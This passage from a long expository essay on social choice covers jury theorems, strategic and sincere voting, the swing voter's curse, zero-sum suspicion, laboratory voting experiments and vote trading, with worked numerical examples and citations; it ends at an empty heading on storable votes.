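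Let m be the share of people who are better off under A, with m above one half, and let p be the probability that a voter correctly identifies their own interest. A gets the votes of the people who gain from it and know this, plus the votes of the people who gain from B but are mistaken. Its expected share of the vote is

mp + (1 − m)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(m − ½)(p − ½).

If p is also above one half, both brackets are positive and A is expected to win. Miller proved that if voters are independent, A's probability of winning is higher than its expected vote share and rises with the number of voters, approaching 1.

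Reliable majority decisions require more voters here than in Condorcet's original setting. If 60% of people gain from A and each voter has a 60% chance of judging their own interest correctly, A's expected vote share is only 52%. A wins about 67% of the time when 61 of 101 voters gain from it, 90% when 601 of 1,001 do, and more than 99.99% when 6,001 of 10,001 do. If everybody gained from A, as in Condorcet's setting, its expected share would be 60%. Its lead over an even split would then be five times as large, so about one twenty-fifth as many voters would give the same reliability.

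Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, reached the same result using the jury theorem. Suppose that everyone is right about their own interest 75% of the time. Someone in the minority then votes for the majority's interest only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance by Condorcet's standard. But because the majority has more members, average competence at finding the majority's interest stays above one half, and the jury theorem for voters of unequal competence applies.

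The result can reverse if one group understands its interests better than the other. Suppose that 60% of people gain from A but recognize this only 55% of the time, whereas the 40% who gain from B recognize it 70% of the time. A's expected share of the vote is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.45, so a large electorate will almost certainly choose B.

In general, a group's influence is its share of voters multiplied by how far its competence exceeds one half. Here, the larger group's influence is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the smaller group's is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The larger group would have to be right more than 63% of the time to win, or more than 83% if the smaller group never made a mistake. Such gaps in knowledge seem likely when a policy has large, visible effects on a few people and small effects on many.

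### Mixed motives

In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff described a case in which some people vote for their own interest and others vote for what they think is right. In the version given in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives*, 40% of voters would gain from A and 60% from B. Within each group, 80% believe B is better for the common good and 20% believe A is. Those who would gain from A vote for their own interest, and those who would gain from B vote their conscience. A therefore gets 52% of the vote, from all of the first group and a fifth of the second.

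In Wolff's example, some people vote their interest and others their conscience. Option A wins even though it serves a minority and only a fifth of the population thinks it serves the common good. Option B would have won with 60% if everyone had voted their interest, and with 80% if everyone had voted their conscience. Wolff concluded that a democratic vote does not reliably reveal either the majority's interest or the common good.

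Berndt Rasmussen replied that error, not mixed motives, causes the problem, and cited a similar 1996 reply by Graham. If all the conscience voters had judged correctly, B would have won with 60%. The same bad result can also occur when everyone has the same motive. If everyone votes for their own interest, but a fifth of those who would gain from B wrongly think that A is better for them, A again gets 52%.

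The reply is right that mixing these two motives does no harm when voters make no errors. When stakes are equal, people in the majority vote for the same option on either motive, and people in the minority who vote their conscience add to that option's lead. These minority voters usually help even when people make mistakes. If one of them judges correctly 75% of the time on either motive, switching from interest to conscience raises their chance of voting for the majority's interest from 25% to 75%.

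But motives still matter in Wolff's case, because they determine whose errors affect the result. A fifth of each group is wrong about the common good, but the people who gain from A vote for their own interest anyway, so only B loses votes to these errors. In Miller's model, B's group has an influence of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and A's has 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If everyone voted for their own interest and a fifth of each group got it wrong, B would win with 56%. Mixed motives are therefore dangerous when they lead the majority to cast most of the mistaken votes, which could easily happen if the common good is harder to judge than one's own interest.

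Some other motives can cause a bad decision without any error. One of Berndt Rasmussen's examples is a selfless voter under a rule that gives people votes in proportion to their stakes. Suppose one person would gain 100 units from A and everyone else together would gain 60 from B. If that person votes for what is best for the others, B wins, although A would produce more total welfare.

### Voting as if one vote decided the result

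These models assume that people vote sincerely, that is, for whichever option their own information favours. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this can be irrational even when everyone wants the same thing. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly split, and an even split is itself evidence about which option is better. A rational voter should therefore ask which option would be better if the other votes were tied.

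Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, give the example of a group of landlords who want a housing tax only if it will raise rents. Each landlord has a 90% chance of seeing evidence that rents will rise if the tax will raise them, and a 40% chance if it will lower them. When all the landlords follow their own evidence, about 90% vote for the tax in the first case and 40% in the second, so the majority in a large group is almost always right.

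Suppose one of eleven landlords initially thinks the two effects are equally likely and has as much to gain as to lose. The other ten are far more likely to split five to five if the tax lowers rents, because 40% support is much closer to an even split than 90% is. The ratio of the two probabilities is (0.4 × 0.6)⁵/(0.9 × 0.1)⁵, or about 135. If this landlord has seen evidence that rents will rise, it reduces those odds only by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. So when the landlord's vote decides the outcome, the odds are still about 60 to 1 that the tax lowers rents, and the landlord should vote against it whatever their own evidence suggests.

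If all eleven did this, the group would ignore its evidence. One equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody can gain by departing alone, gives a better outcome. In it, landlords who see evidence that rents will fall always vote against the tax, and those who see evidence that rents will rise vote for it about 83% of the time. The group is then right about 92% of the time, compared with 88% under sincere voting. Occasionally voting against evidence that rents will rise compensates for how often that evidence is misleading.

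In 1998, Andrew McLennan gave a general reply to the worry about sincere voting. When all voters have the same interests, the combination of strategies that gives the group the best expected result is an equilibrium. If one voter could gain by changing strategy, everyone else would gain too, so the combination would not have been the best. So whenever sincere voting would make a large electorate almost certain to be right, some equilibrium does as well.

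This does not guarantee that voters will reach a good equilibrium. If three of the eleven landlords always vote against the tax and the other eight follow their evidence, the group is right about 96% of the time, but the landlords would have to agree on which three always vote against it. There are also very bad equilibria. If all eleven vote for the tax regardless of the evidence, no single landlord can change the result, so none has a reason to vote differently.

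Sincere voting can also become rational again if some people have no evidence. Meirowitz and Acharya (2015) found that in a large enough electorate with such voters, people who have evidence follow it unless all types of voter back the same option. The uninformed voters can offset the bias in the evidence, much as the three fixed votes do among the landlords.

Voters in a large electorate may also give this reasoning little weight. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, point out that the tie is often exponentially rare, yet it determines how everyone votes. In the landlord example, sincere voting in a large group already gives an almost perfect result, so voters can gain at most a tiny amount by abandoning it, alone or together. Laboratory experiments can test whether people actually reason from the tied case.

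### Abstention and unanimous juries

The same reasoning can make it rational to abstain. Suppose three people want to choose the correct option from A and B. One knows which it is, and the other two know only that A is correct with probability 0.6. If both of them vote for A, they outvote the informed person whenever B is correct, so the group is right 60% of the time. If one of them abstains, the vote is tied whenever B is correct, and breaking the tie with a coin toss makes the group right 80% of the time. If both abstain, the group is always right.

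An uninformed vote in this example changes the result only by cancelling an informed one. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, named the problem by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. They showed that uninformed voters may prefer to abstain even when voting costs nothing. In equilibrium, a substantial share of the electorate can abstain, even though all of them would favour one candidate if they had to vote. In the model of costly voting, by contrast, people stay at home because they have little at stake. An observer therefore cannot tell from abstention alone whether someone lacks a stake or lacks information.

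Uninformed voters sometimes help more by voting than by abstaining. If the group of three gains a partisan who votes for A whatever the truth is, one uninformed person should vote for B to cancel the partisan's vote and the other should abstain, so that the informed person decides the outcome.

The same two economists later studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, a case that Acemoglu (2017) also discusses in *Political Economy Lecture 3*. Suppose each of twelve jurors has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the jurors want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. A juror's vote matters only when the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven follow their evidence, guilt is then about a million times as likely as innocence, even when the remaining juror's own evidence points to innocence. That juror should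 therefore vote to convict.

In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict about 81% of the time. The jury then convicts 14% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. The share of innocent defendants convicted rises towards 16% as the jury grows. If seven votes were enough to convict, jurors could vote according to their evidence, and the jury would convict about 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquit about 2% of guilty ones.

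A rule meant to protect defendants can therefore lead to more wrongful convictions. The risk depends on the standard of proof. If jurors want to be 90% sure before convicting, a unanimous jury of twelve convicts only about 0.7% of innocent defendants. The calculation also assumes that jurors vote without talking to each other, whereas real jurors can compare their evidence first.

### Zero-sum thinking

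McLennan's argument depends on everyone wanting the same result. When interests conflict, a voter may gain from a change of strategy that makes the group worse off. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows how this can defeat a policy that every voter would support if nobody had private information.

In one example, Ann, Bella and Carol vote on a reform. The status quo gives each of them 0. Under the reform, two of them gain 2 units each and the third loses 3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. The reform therefore raises total welfare by 1 unit, or a third of a unit per person on average. It would pass unanimously if none of them knew who would lose, and by 2 votes to 1 if they all knew.

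Now suppose that each person has a small chance, λ, of privately learning how the reform would affect her. Informed winners vote for it and informed losers vote against it. Suppose also that uninformed people vote against it, and consider whether Ann, who is uninformed, would want to do otherwise:

1. Ann's vote matters only if Bella and Carol vote differently. Say that Bella votes for the reform and Carol votes against it.
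2. Only an informed winner would vote for the reform, so Bella must be a winner. Either Ann or Carol is the other winner.
3. If Carol is the loser, she votes against the reform whether or not she is informed. If Carol is the other winner, she votes against it only if she is uninformed, which has probability 1 − λ.
4. The odds that Ann is a winner are therefore 1 to 1 − λ, which is a probability of 1/(2 − λ). When λ is small, this is close to one half, down from two thirds at the start.
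5. With an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 3, Ann expects to lose half a unit from the reform, so she votes against it.

Ann needs at least a 60% chance of winning to support the reform, so she opposes it whenever λ is below one third. Bella and Carol reason the same way when they are uninformed, so the suspicion is self-fulfilling. The reform passes only if both winners are informed, which happens 1% of the time if λ is 0.1.

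There is also a good equilibrium, in which uninformed people vote for the reform. The only possible vote against it then comes from an informed loser. If Ann is uninformed, she can conclude that if her vote matters, someone else must be the loser. She therefore votes for the reform, and it always passes. The two equilibria have the same payoffs and information, but differ in what each person expects the others to do.

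Ali and colleagues generalised the example to any odd number of voters, n, who all have the same prospects beforehand. An uninformed voter might find out that k other voters have learned that they would gain from the reform, and that nobody has learned that they would lose. This is encouraging if it suggests that the reform has many winners, but discouraging if those k voters have taken some of a limited number of winning places. The decision is adversely correlated if, for some k between 1 and (n − 1)/2, the uninformed voter would expect to lose from the reform.

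When private information is rare, the reform almost certainly passes in every equilibrium unless the decision is adversely correlated. If it is, there is a bad equilibrium in which the reform almost certainly fails. Ali and colleagues also proved that a good equilibrium always exists, but they doubt that a large electorate would reliably coordinate on it. Allowing abstention does not remove the bad equilibrium, because uninformed people do not want to leave the decision to others whose gain may be their loss.

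The bad equilibrium can exist in a large electorate even when private information is common. Suppose that two thirds of voters would gain from the reform. If half of the electorate turns out to be winners, the remaining half contains one winner for every two losers. An uninformed voter would then oppose the reform if a loser's loss is more than half of a winner's gain. But the reform raises total welfare as long as the loss is less than twice the gain. Between these limits, a reform that would raise total welfare can fail. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, the bad equilibrium exists even if almost two thirds of voters know how the reform would affect them.

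Compensation can remove the problem. If each winner in the three-person example paid the loser 1.1 units, the payoffs would be 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. Ann would then expect to gain from the reform even if her chance of winning were only 50%. For this reason, Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining programmes for displaced workers could make voters more willing to support a trade agreement.

Whether adverse correlation arises also depends on the kind of news voters receive. News only about the number of winners, such as a forecast of economic growth, never causes it. News only about who the winners will be causes it if the losses are large enough compared with the gains. The problem gets worse if voters know that an elite minority is especially likely to benefit.

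Ali and colleagues connect the model to the campaigns against British membership of the European Union and against the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. In these campaigns, politicians presented elite support as a sign that ordinary people would lose. The cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because they also fit the view in most earlier research that zero-sum thinking is a psychological trait. The model does show that such suspicion can arise among rational voters without hostility between groups.

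### Voters who agree only some of the time

In many elections, voters would agree if one candidate were clearly better but would otherwise divide along ideological lines. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, models this with a number θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Everyone prefers candidate A if θ is below a threshold π, and everyone prefers B if it is above 1 − π. In between, each voter prefers the ideologically closer candidate, and voters are equally likely to lean either way. Nobody observes θ, but each voter gets a private signal that favours B with probability θ.

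If everyone voted according to their signals, a tie in a large electorate would suggest that θ is close to one half and the candidates are about equally good. A voter who reasons from the tied case would then prefer the candidate they lean towards, so voting by signal cannot be an equilibrium.

If everyone instead votes by ideology, a tie carries no information about θ, so each voter has only their own signal. A signal in favour of B raises the expected value of θ from one half to two thirds. When π is at most one third, meaning that voters would disagree in at least a third of all elections, this increase is too small to make someone who leans towards A switch. Odora proved that voting by ideology is then the only equilibrium in which all voters use the same strategy and the two ideological types respond to evidence in mirror-image ways.

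If π is 0.3, one candidate is better for everybody in 60% of elections, but the better candidate wins only half of these because ideology decides them all. If disagreement is less common, voters in small electorates give their signals some weight, but that weight shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

This outcome depends on details of the model. Odora contrasts it with a 1997 theorem by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, in which large electorates make full use of scattered information even though voters' preferences differ in fairly general ways. Odora's model also excludes abstention and discussion before the vote. Discussion may not help much, since Odora found in earlier work that people whose interests partly conflict in this way generally cannot all be expected to report their signals truthfully.

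### Opposed groups that coordinate

Landlords and tenants disagree about a housing tax whatever its effect on rents. Deng and colleagues assumed that any set of voters can coordinate, and asked when the larger of two such groups is certain to get the outcome it would want if it knew the facts.

With the evidence in the landlord example, a large group of landlords does best to vote for the tax about 77% of the time after evidence that rents will rise and never after evidence that they will fall. About 69% of the landlords then vote for the option that is better for them, whichever way rents go. Tenants can respond by all voting for the same option, but the landlords still win if they make up more than about 72% of the electorate, because 69% of them is then more than half of all voters.

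Below that threshold, no outcome is stable. If the tenants all vote for the tax, the landlords have reason to support it less often, and the tenants then do better by voting against it. Better evidence lowers the threshold, which would be one half if everyone knew the tax's effect.

Han and colleagues found that the larger group can do better if coordination is limited. Even with a slight majority, there is a stable outcome in which it gets what it would want if fully informed, as long as no more than a certain share of the electorate can act together. That share depends on the size of the majority and the quality of the evidence, but it does not fall to zero as the majority shrinks.

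### Information that takes effort

Heese (2022) shows in *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* that a minority with large stakes can win if voters must make an effort to learn which option is better for them. Everyone in the model has one vote and must use it, so turnout does not affect the result.

In Heese's model, each voter chooses how accurate their information will be, and greater accuracy takes more effort. In one equilibrium, the group whose members have more accurate information in total wins. Miller's model makes the same comparison by multiplying each group's size by the amount its members' competence exceeds one half, but in Heese's model competence depends on how much people care. If the effort required rises with the square of accuracy, each voter in the simplest example chooses accuracy in proportion to their stake. The group with the larger total stake is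 then more likely to win.

Heese calculated the results for 31 voters, each with a two-thirds chance of belonging to the larger group. With equal stakes, the larger group's preferred option wins 65% of the time. This falls to 50% if members of the smaller group have twice as much at stake, and to 21% if they have four times as much.

By the same logic, 49 people with stakes of 10 would probably beat 51 people with stakes of 1 if both groups were initially unsure how to vote. In the example at the beginning, everyone knew which option was better for them, so the 51 voted together and won. Shared uncertainty gives the people who care most a reason to become better informed, so the strength of their preferences can affect the result.

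Even without larger stakes, a group can win because its members can get information more easily, as insiders on a committee may, or because they start with similar beliefs and so don't cancel out each other's votes. The more steeply the effort needed for accuracy rises, the less difference higher stakes make. There are also other equilibria, including one in which voters learn so little that their initial beliefs determine the result.

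## Laboratory experiments on voting groups

Models of strategic voting assume that people think about when their own vote will decide the outcome. Election records rarely show whether they do, because researchers don't know what information each voter had or which option was right. Researchers can test the assumption in a laboratory, where they control both.

A typical design uses two jars of ten coloured balls, as Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016) did in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*. One jar holds seven red balls and three blue, and the other holds seven blue and three red. A computer secretly picks one jar. A member who draws a ball from it sees the colour privately, and that colour indicates the correct jar 70% of the time. Everyone then votes on which jar was picked, and all members earn money if the group's decision is correct. Subjects usually repeat the task many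 times in newly mixed groups.

The experimenter chooses the 70%, so the results don't measure how competent real voters are. The draws are also independent once the jar is fixed, so no misleading news report or shared theory can mislead everyone at once. The design can test how people use information of known quality when they know what they stand to gain. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2015) note in an earlier version of their paper that data on real juries and committees generally lack this detail.

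### Unanimous juries and discussion

In theory, jurors who must be unanimous to convict should sometimes vote to convict against their own evidence. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Subjects in groups of three and six judged between a jar that stood for guilt and one that stood for innocence, using evidence that was right 70% of the time. In equilibrium, subjects whose evidence points to innocence should vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. They did so a little over a third of the time in the smaller groups and nearly half the time in the larger ones.

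Subjects therefore voted strategically, but they responded less to group size than the theory predicts. This affects verdicts because a jury of six must be unanimous to convict. If jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 65% of the time and jurors with evidence of guilt always do, the jury convicts 19% of innocent defendants. At 50%, it convicts about 8%. In the experiment, unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, contrary to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

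In the same calculation, the share of guilty defendants who go free rises from 48% to 62%. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, roughly one verdict in three is wrong in both cases, so unanimous juries were not necessarily more accurate than the theory predicts.

These jurors voted without communicating. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also let some groups take a non-binding straw vote first, and most subjects used it to reveal their evidence honestly. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let groups of nine exchange messages freely before voting by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes, much as the theory predicts, but discussion reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule, even in groups whose members had partly conflicting interests. Subjects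 generally shared their evidence truthfully with the whole group.

If nine people each have evidence that is right 70% of the time and pool it, they can identify the jar about 90% of the time. After an honest discussion, the number of votes required hardly matters. But the laboratory is a favourable setting for discussion because each message adds independent evidence, whereas people who discuss a real policy have often read the same reports.

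### Whether uninformed voters abstain

According to the theory of the swing voter's curse, uninformed people should abstain or vote to cancel out known partisans. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) tested both predictions in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, using committees of fewer than ten voters. Some members learned the correct answer and others learned nothing. In some treatments, the committee also included partisans who always voted for the same option.

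Subjects behaved much as the theory predicts. Uninformed members tended to abstain when there were no partisans and to vote against the partisans' option when there were, even though this could mean voting for the option they had initially thought less likely to be correct. They adjusted incompletely and to different degrees, but turnout, margins of victory and decision quality were all close to the predictions.

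This is good evidence that people can understand when their vote might do harm. But the subjects knew for certain whether they were informed. Outside the laboratory, someone who is confidently wrong has no reason to abstain, so abstention protects a group better from voters who know they are uninformed than from voters who are misinformed.

### Paying for information

When information is costly, a larger group may make worse decisions because its members rely on each other to acquire it. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this with 368 undergraduates in groups of 3, 7 or 13. Each subject could pay to draw a ball for information before voting, and everyone had to vote. A correct group decision earned each member 100 points, and a draw cost 5, 8 or 25 points.

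A draw that is right 70% of the time raises a voter's chance of picking the correct jar by 20 percentage points, but this affects the result only if the other votes are tied. In a group of three where the other two have bought draws, the probability of a tie is 0.42, so a draw is worth 0.42 × 0.2 × 100 = 8.4 points and everyone should buy at a price of 8. In a group of seven, the probability of a tie is at most 0.31, so a draw is worth at most 6.25 points. At the same price, nobody should buy, and the group would do no better than a coin toss.

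| Accuracy of a draw | Group size | Cost in points | Bought: theory | Bought: actual | Correct decisions: theory | Correct decisions: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 70% | 7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 70% | 3 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 70% | 7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 13 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
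| 100% | 3 | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 100% | 7 | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

When imperfect draws cost 5 or 8 points, people in groups of 3 bought fewer than the theory predicts, while people in larger groups bought more than it predicts. The larger groups therefore made better decisions, as Condorcet would have expected. They also earned more after paying for information. When draws cost 8 points, average net earnings were about 60 points in groups of 3, 67 in groups of 7 and 72 in groups of 13.

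When a draw revealed the jar for certain, subjects behaved much more as the theory predicts, and accuracy fell from 99% to 95% as groups grew from three to seven. Bhattacharya and colleagues think certainty may help subjects see that they can rely on others. They attribute most of the excess buying of imperfect draws to a dislike of risk, combined with choices that respond only roughly to costs and benefits.

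Although the free-rider problem was weaker than predicted, it could still be serious in a national election. A subject in a group of 13 where nobody else bought information would have had a 23% chance of casting the deciding vote. People who pay 8 points for information in that situation might not spend an evening studying a tax proposal that millions of others will vote on.

### Trust in better-informed people

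In the model of zero-sum thinking, uninformed people suspect that a reform's informed supporters will gain at their expense. Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) tested a simple form of this reasoning in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*. Two people chose between a safe option, which paid each $12 or $16 depending on the round, and a risky option, which paid each $10 or $20 with equal probability. The group took the risky option only if both voted for it.

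In some rounds, the two had shared interests, so the risky option paid both $20 or both $10. In others, their interests were opposed, so it paid one $20 and the other $10. One person knew the payoffs, and the other knew only whether their interests were shared or opposed.

The informed person should vote for the risky option only if it will pay them $20. If interests are shared, the uninformed person should always vote for it too, because it can pass only when it is good for both. If interests are opposed, the uninformed person should always vote for the safe option. Some people might avoid opposed outcomes only because they dislike inequality, so the 86 subjects in the main treatment also played rounds in which neither person knew the payoffs. The table shows how often an uninformed person voted for the risky option.

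| Safe payment | Interests | Neither person informed | Other person informed | Theory when other is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | Opposed | 78% | 48% | 0% |
| $12 | Shared | 88% | 86% | 100% |
| $16 | Opposed | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| $16 | Shared | 8% | 33% | 100% |

Subjects became more suspicious of an informed person with opposed interests and more trusting of one with shared interests, as the theory predicts. But only 21% made the predicted choice in all four situations. More subjects consistently made the predicted choice when interests were opposed (52% always chose the safe option) than when they were shared (30% always chose the risky one).

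Distrust made sense for the individual but could reduce the pair's total earnings. When the safe option paid $12 and interests were opposed, the risky option paid the two people $30 in total, compared with $24 for the safe one. Knowing that the other person had inside information made subjects much less likely to vote for the risky option. When interests were shared and the safe option paid $16, distrust cost both people money, because someone who trusted an informed and self-interested partner could expect an average of $18.

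Part of the problem was uncertainty about how the other person would vote. When Ali and colleagues replaced that person with a computer that followed a known, self-interested rule, the share of subjects who made every choice as predicted rose to 40%. They then asked these subjects what they could infer from the computer's vote. Almost 90% answered every question correctly, but many still failed to apply the reasoning when they played again.

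People who wrongly trust an opponent lose money and can learn from it, but those who wrongly distrust an ally get the safe payment and never find out what they missed. Ali and colleagues therefore gave some subjects feedback only on their own payoff and told others what the risky option would have paid and how the other person had voted. Afterwards, 63% of the first group and 76% of the second consistently trusted an informed person who shared their interests. The fuller feedback made little difference to how subjects treated opponents. This suggests that mistaken zero-sum thinking can survive repeated experience, but the votes involved only two people and required unanimity, so the size of the effect in a large election is unknown.

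### Voting over money

Members voting on redistribution disagree about who should have the money, so the vote has no hidden correct answer. In a standard model of taxation, a group pools its tax revenue and shares it equally. People who earn less than average gain from a tax until it discourages so much work that their share of the revenue stops growing. Since the median earner usually earns less than average, a self-interested majority should vote for some redistribution, and for more when earnings are more unequal.

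In *Equilibrium Tax Rates and Income Redistribution*, Agranov and Palfrey (2015) had subjects work for pay at different wage rates and then set a tax by voting. Taxes were higher when wages were more unequal, and the average tax was almost exactly the one best for the median earner. It made little difference whether subjects voted on the tax directly or elected candidates who proposed one. Concern for others had a negligible effect on voting or work.

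Other experiments have found that fairness can affect the result, but only if fair-minded people hold the deciding votes. *Inequality Aversion and Voting on Redistribution* (Höchtl, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2012) compared groups with a rich majority and groups with a poor majority. If three of five voters are rich, one rich voter who dislikes inequality can join the two poor voters to pass a transfer. If three of the five are poor, they can pass it without help, so the generosity of the rich makes no difference. In those groups, the results looked as though everybody had voted selfishly.

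These majorities served themselves, but they may not have lowered social welfare. Although taxes that discourage work reduce the group's total earnings, they may still raise the sum of utilities if a dollar is worth more to someone with little money. An experiment that records only payments can't measure that difference in value.

Majorities sometimes fail to serve even their own interests. In a hypothetical game, two people earn 9 each if both cooperate and 5 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person earns 3 and the other earns 11. Not cooperating always pays better, so both end up with 5. A tax of 1 on anyone who cooperates and 4 on anyone who doesn't would lower every payoff, but cooperating would then always pay better, so both would earn 8.

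In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (2018), Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster found that most subjects voted against such policies. Subjects noticed the direct cost but underestimated how much the policy would change other people's behaviour. In a review of experiments on democratic institutions, Dal Bó reports that support for efficient rules may depend on how well voters understand the situation. Here everyone has the same interests and the same payoff table, so neither selfishness nor missing information explains the bad decision.

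Groups can also choose how large a majority to require. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a stricter requirement protects people from harmful decisions made against their will, but makes agreement slower and harder to reach. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested this argument in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*. Groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when reaching a decision was costly and being outvoted was not, and less restrictive rules led to higher group profits. When groups choose their own rules, some of the difference in profits could come from differences between the groups themselves.

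### Cooperation under voted rules

The same selection problem arises when researchers ask whether people obey a rule more readily because they voted for it. Suppose that supporters of a rule cooperate 70% of the time and opponents 30%, whether the rule is imposed or adopted by vote. If half the population supports the rule, cooperation will average 50% in groups that have it imposed on them. Groups that adopt it by vote will contain more supporters, and if the share is three-quarters, cooperation will average 60% even though voting has changed nobody's behaviour.

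Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. Subjects in groups of four played ten rounds of a game in pairs. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. The group then voted on whether to fine people who defected against a cooperator, which would reduce their 60 points to 48.

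After the vote, a computer decided at random whether to count the votes or ignore them. If it ignored them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. The subjects learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided it, then played ten more rounds. Some people who had voted for the fine therefore got it through the vote and others from the computer. Dal Bó and colleagues could compare people and groups that had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, which removed the difference between supporters and opponents.

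The fine increased cooperation 40% more when the group had voted for it than when it was imposed. For instance, a fine that raised the cooperation rate by 20 percentage points when imposed would raise it by 28 points when chosen by vote. People in groups that voted for the fine also learned that it had at least some support, but Dal Bó and colleagues found that this information did not explain the difference.

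Voting for the fine together may have helped people coordinate by making mutual cooperation the obvious thing to expect. With the fine in place, cooperating was the best choice only for someone at least 94% sure that the other person would cooperate too.

A later analysis, *The Democracy Effect* by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, fits this explanation. They removed selection in another way, by weighting supporters and opponents by their shares of the whole population instead of their shares in the groups that adopted the policy. In the example above, this would lower the 60% to 50% and eliminate the false effect. Using this method, they confirmed the 2010 result but found no effect of voting in an experiment where people's pay for a task did not depend on anyone else's effort.

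The benefit is also less reliable when members can still gain by free-riding after the group adopts a rule. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (2023) reviews such experiments and reports that many found more cooperation under voted rules, while others found no difference. The 2025 published version, *A Dividend of Democracy*, concludes that the effect has not been established as a general pattern and seems to depend on culture. For example, Vollan and colleagues (2017) found that students and workers in China cooperated most when an outside authority imposed the rule.

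Voting can also reduce cooperation. Tyran and Feld (2006) found that a mild rule worked better when a group had chosen it, but cooperation fell when the group had voted it down. The overall benefit of holding a vote therefore depends partly on how often groups accept useful rules.

Most laws bind people who never voted on them. In *Inherited Institutions*, Langenbach studied this by having one group of subjects vote on a rule and then passing the rule on to a second group. The second group knew how the rule had come about but not how well the first group had cooperated. The first group cooperated more under a rule they had chosen than under the same rule imposed at random. The second group did not cooperate more when the first group had chosen the rule, but they cooperated slightly less if the first group had rejected it.

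## Trials of voting rules that record how much people care

Voters have a reason to exaggerate when asked how much an issue matters to them, so several rules require a voter who wants more say on one issue to give up votes on another, part of a fixed budget, or money.

### Trading votes

Suppose a nine-member council consists of three groups of three. Project X would give each member of the first group 5 units of welfare, and project Y would do the same for the second group. Each project would make everyone outside the group it benefits lose 1 unit. If everyone votes in their own interest, both projects fail by 6 votes to 3. If the first two groups agree to support each other's project, both pass. The six members of those groups each end up 4 units better off and the other three each lose 2, so total welfare rises by 18.

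If the gain were 3 and the loss 2, the first two groups would still make the deal, because each of their members would be 1 unit better off. But the other three members would each lose 4, and total welfare would fall by 6. In this council, the deal benefits the traders whenever the gain is larger than the loss, but it raises total welfare only if the gain is more than twice the loss.

A series of vote trades can even leave all the traders worse off. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes an example that Riker and Brams published in 1973. The table shows what each of three legislators would gain or lose from six bills.

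| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Legislator 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Legislator 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trading, every bill passes by 2 votes to 1 and each legislator gains 2 units overall. Legislator 2 then gives legislator 3 a vote on X in return for a vote on Y, and both bills fail. Each trader avoids a loss of 4 and gives up a gain of 2, but legislator 1 loses 6. Legislators 1 and 2 make a similar trade on W and Z, and legislators 1 and 3 on T and V. Each legislator gains 2 from each of two trades and loses 6 from the third. All six bills fail, so everyone ends up with 0 instead of 2.

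A leader who decides what goes into each bill can cause similar harm without any explicit trades. Suppose each of three projects benefits a different voter by 3 units and harms the other two by 2 units each. Each project would fail on its own, and so would a bill containing all three, since everyone would lose 1 unit. But the leader can write three bills, one for each pair of projects, containing half of each project in the pair. Each bill makes two voters half a unit better off, so all three pass. Together they enact all three projects in full, and everyone loses 1 unit.

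Selling votes for money doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Ann and Alex would gain 12 and 10 from a proposal and Bob would lose 30. Bob needs to buy only one vote to defeat it. But if Alex sells, Ann's vote no longer affects the result, so Ann would sell at any price, and Bob doesn't need a second vote. So no price makes the supply of votes equal the demand. In a model that allows people to choose randomly between buying and selling, a single buyer ends up with a majority of the votes. In large electorates, this produces less welfare than ordinary majority rule.

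Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient, and that any gains depend on strong assumptions. They find more promise in rules that let voters move their own votes between issues.

### Storable votes

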